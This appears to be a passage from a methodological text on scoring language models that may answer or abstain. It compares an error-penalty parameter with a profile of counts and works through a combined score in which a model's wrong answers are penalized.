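An error penalty is the better choice when someone can estimate the harm of an error relative to the benefit of a correct answer. If correcting a support system's wrong reply takes three times as long as a correct reply saves, *L* should be 3. The mix of answerable and unanswerable items then has to resemble the questions users ask, because a penalty score pools all the items. A penalty also works on a test like SimpleQA, where *b* does not exist.

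When users differ in how much an error harms them, a profile is more useful than any single penalty. The profile can be short, because the five counts in the first section's table, which cover right, wrong and abstained on both kinds of item, are enough to calculate *a*, *b*, their product, their minimum and the penalty score for any *L*. Paired accuracy also requires the results for each pair, and an accuracy–coverage curve requires the model's confidence in each answer.

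A designer who wants to require both abilities and discourage wrong guesses could apply the penalty to the answerable items alone and multiply the result by *b*. With *L* = 1, the first section's model would get (70 − 20)/100 = 0.50 on the answerable items and 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 overall. Declining the 20 questions it got wrong would raise its overall score to 0.42. However, the penalized answer score can be negative, in which case a higher *b* would lower the overall score, so the designer would have to count negative scores as zero.
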